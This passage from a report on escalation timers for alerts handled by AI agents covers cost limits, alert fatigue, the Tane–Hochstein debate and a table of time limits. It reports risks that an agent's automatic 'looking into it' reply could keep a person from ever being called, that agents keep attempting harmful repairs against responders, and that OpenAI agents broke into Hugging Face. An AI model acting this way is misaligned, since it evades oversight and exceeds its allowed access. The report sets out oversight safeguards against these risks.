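With a fixed 30-minute limit, the system would call a person only after the busy queue had cost $180, and at night it would wake the manager over $3.

Elapsed time can also be a poor measure of harm. The 18-day Cloudflare incident was minor, and Talluri and colleagues found that the longest failures that service operators reported were low in severity. A $60,000 payment with an unknown outcome probably justifies calling a person within minutes, even if nothing else is waiting. A company can therefore set a limit on the value of unconfirmed payments as well as on the queue.

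The system should still keep a time limit as a backup. If the agents have crashed, no orders join the queue and no money is at risk, so the other limits would never trigger.

### How people respond to alerts

Even a prompt response may not end an outage quickly. According to Chu and colleagues, users' complaints began to rise at about 5:30 pm during a ChatGPT failure on 10 April 2024. OpenAI's staff started investigating at 5:56, found the cause at 8:39 and had resolved the problem by 8:56. Finding the cause took 163 minutes, compared with about 39 in a typical incident. The $60 call in the example ends the waiting cost only because the manager has another way to buy parts. If the manager could only help repair the ledger, the waiting would continue during the diagnosis.

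Physical repairs can take longer still. Ahmad and Dobson found that in power failures with about ten or more overlapping outages, the first repair typically came about 100 minutes after the failure began, including the crew's travel time. In smaller failures, the time to first repair varied far more, from one minute to 2.7 days. It may be more consistent in larger failures because utilities have set procedures for them.

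People can also receive an alert but not act on it quickly, as with OpenAI's flagged training run, or miss it among hundreds of others, as in Amazon's October outage. False alarms like those in the telescope example make this worse. Tane (2026), writing from an engineer's perspective in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, says that everybody acknowledges a team's noisiest alert without reading it.

An acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that somebody is working on the problem. *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026) proposes two signals. Anyone, including an agent, may mark an alert as "received", but only an authorised person on duty may mark it as "owned". The escalation timer resets only when somebody marks the alert as "owned". If "received" also reset the timer, an agent that automatically replies "looking into it" could keep the software from ever calling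 the next person.

Sato's controller watches for hasty approvals, but this has a similar weakness because a careless reviewer can also be slow. A company could directly measure how often the manager approves bad orders by adding fake ones with obvious errors to the queue and making sure that none can reach a supplier. If the manager approved three out of 20, the estimated error rate would be 15%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even 3% would be a good reason to keep an exposure cap on approved orders.

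### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

In August 2026 two software engineers disagreed about whether the first call should go to a person. Boris Tane proposed that AI agents should investigate every alert, fix what they can, and call a person only for something truly new. Tane, who is building a company around this idea, argues that companies keep alerts rare because human attention is scarce, and that cheap agents remove this constraint.

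The break-even rule supports part of this argument. If an agent's investigation costs $1 and can end the cost of waiting, the company should wait only 30 seconds before asking the agent. Some companies already do this. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses its own model as the first responder when software builds and deployments fail. Those failures seem a low-risk place to start, since they usually delay engineers before they affect customers.

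A day after Tane's post, Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepted that agents will fix many problems but predicted a different kind of failure, in which an agent tries to repair a problem it can't solve and makes it worse. People join late, have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, and may have to work against an agent that keeps attempting repairs. Hochstein cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways people don't expect.

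Their disagreement comes down to how often a repair attempt works and how much harm a bad one does. Suppose an attempt takes *k* minutes, succeeds with probability *p*, and has a probability *q* of causing extra damage that costs *H*. Trying before calling a person is worthwhile when

*p* × $60 > $2 × *k* + *q* × *H*.

A harmless five-minute attempt is worth making if its success rate is above one in six. If the attempt also has a 5% chance of causing $200 of damage, the success rate has to exceed one in three. If the possible damage is $1,000, the attempt is not worth making even if it is certain to fix the original fault.

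Tests suggest that models find faults more easily than they repair them. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026), five language models identified the failing service in 88% to 100% of cases with DNS faults, the type of fault that began Amazon's outage. None of the repairs they proposed for those faults was valid, although all their repairs for an overloaded processor were. The five models came from Chinese developers, and the strongest American models might do better.

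Tane suggests starting with a two-week trial in which an agent can read a team's data but change nothing. The agent investigates the team's noisiest alert, and engineers count how often they reached a conclusion that the agent missed. This is safe, but it tests diagnosis, not repair. If the noisiest alert is nearly always false, an agent that answered "false alarm" every time would look excellent. A company should add some real faults to the trial before it lets the agent change anything.

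Hochstein's worry is the stronger one for repairs that are hard to undo. Tane's proposal partly answers it, because the agent often submits its fix for a person to approve, but somebody still has to be awake to do that during an outage at night. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent investigate immediately and make a few changes that the company has tested and can reverse. The countdown to calling a person should keep running while the agent works, and a failed repair should trigger the call at once. The person who answers also needs one command that stops all further repairs.

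### Time limits in the cases

The table sorts the time limits from the earlier cases by which of the three clocks they set. Some set two, and California's rule for emergency lines sets none, because it limits how long people take to answer once a call is made.

| Case | Time limit | What happens then | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar telescope at Ganyu | Three failed checks, each with a 5-second timeout | Control passes to a simpler system | Detection |
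| Amazon's example circuit breaker | Five timeouts in a row, or half of calls failing within 60 seconds | The software blocks further calls | Detection |
| Deribit | About 5 seconds without a heartbeat | The exchange cancels the trader's orders | Detection and abandonment |
| Kraken's recommended timer | 60 seconds without a renewal | The exchange cancels every order in the account | Detection and abandonment |
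| Amazon's example runbook | 5 minutes of complete failure, or 15 minutes with an error rate above 50% | Staff take over by hand | Escalation |
| *AgentCity* | 30 minutes by default | A person has to review the work | Escalation, with a second timer for abandonment |
| Sato's draft, for each person | At least 60 seconds | By default, the controller contacts the next person | Escalation |
| Sato's draft, three people with 300 seconds each | 16 minutes without any reply | The controller suspends the order or ends the session | Abandonment, if it ends the session |
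| T2 contingency payments | As many hours before 10 pm as the payments need | Crisis managers decide whether to settle by hand | Escalation |
| T2 business day | 10 pm | Latest appropriate closing time | Abandonment |
| Swedish offline card payments | 7 days | The agreed period of offline purchases ends | Abandonment |
| Waymo in the blackout | 55 minutes after requests surged (observed, not a set limit) | Waymo suspended its ride service | Abandonment |
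| California's emergency line for robotaxis | 30 seconds | Company staff must have answered | None of the three |
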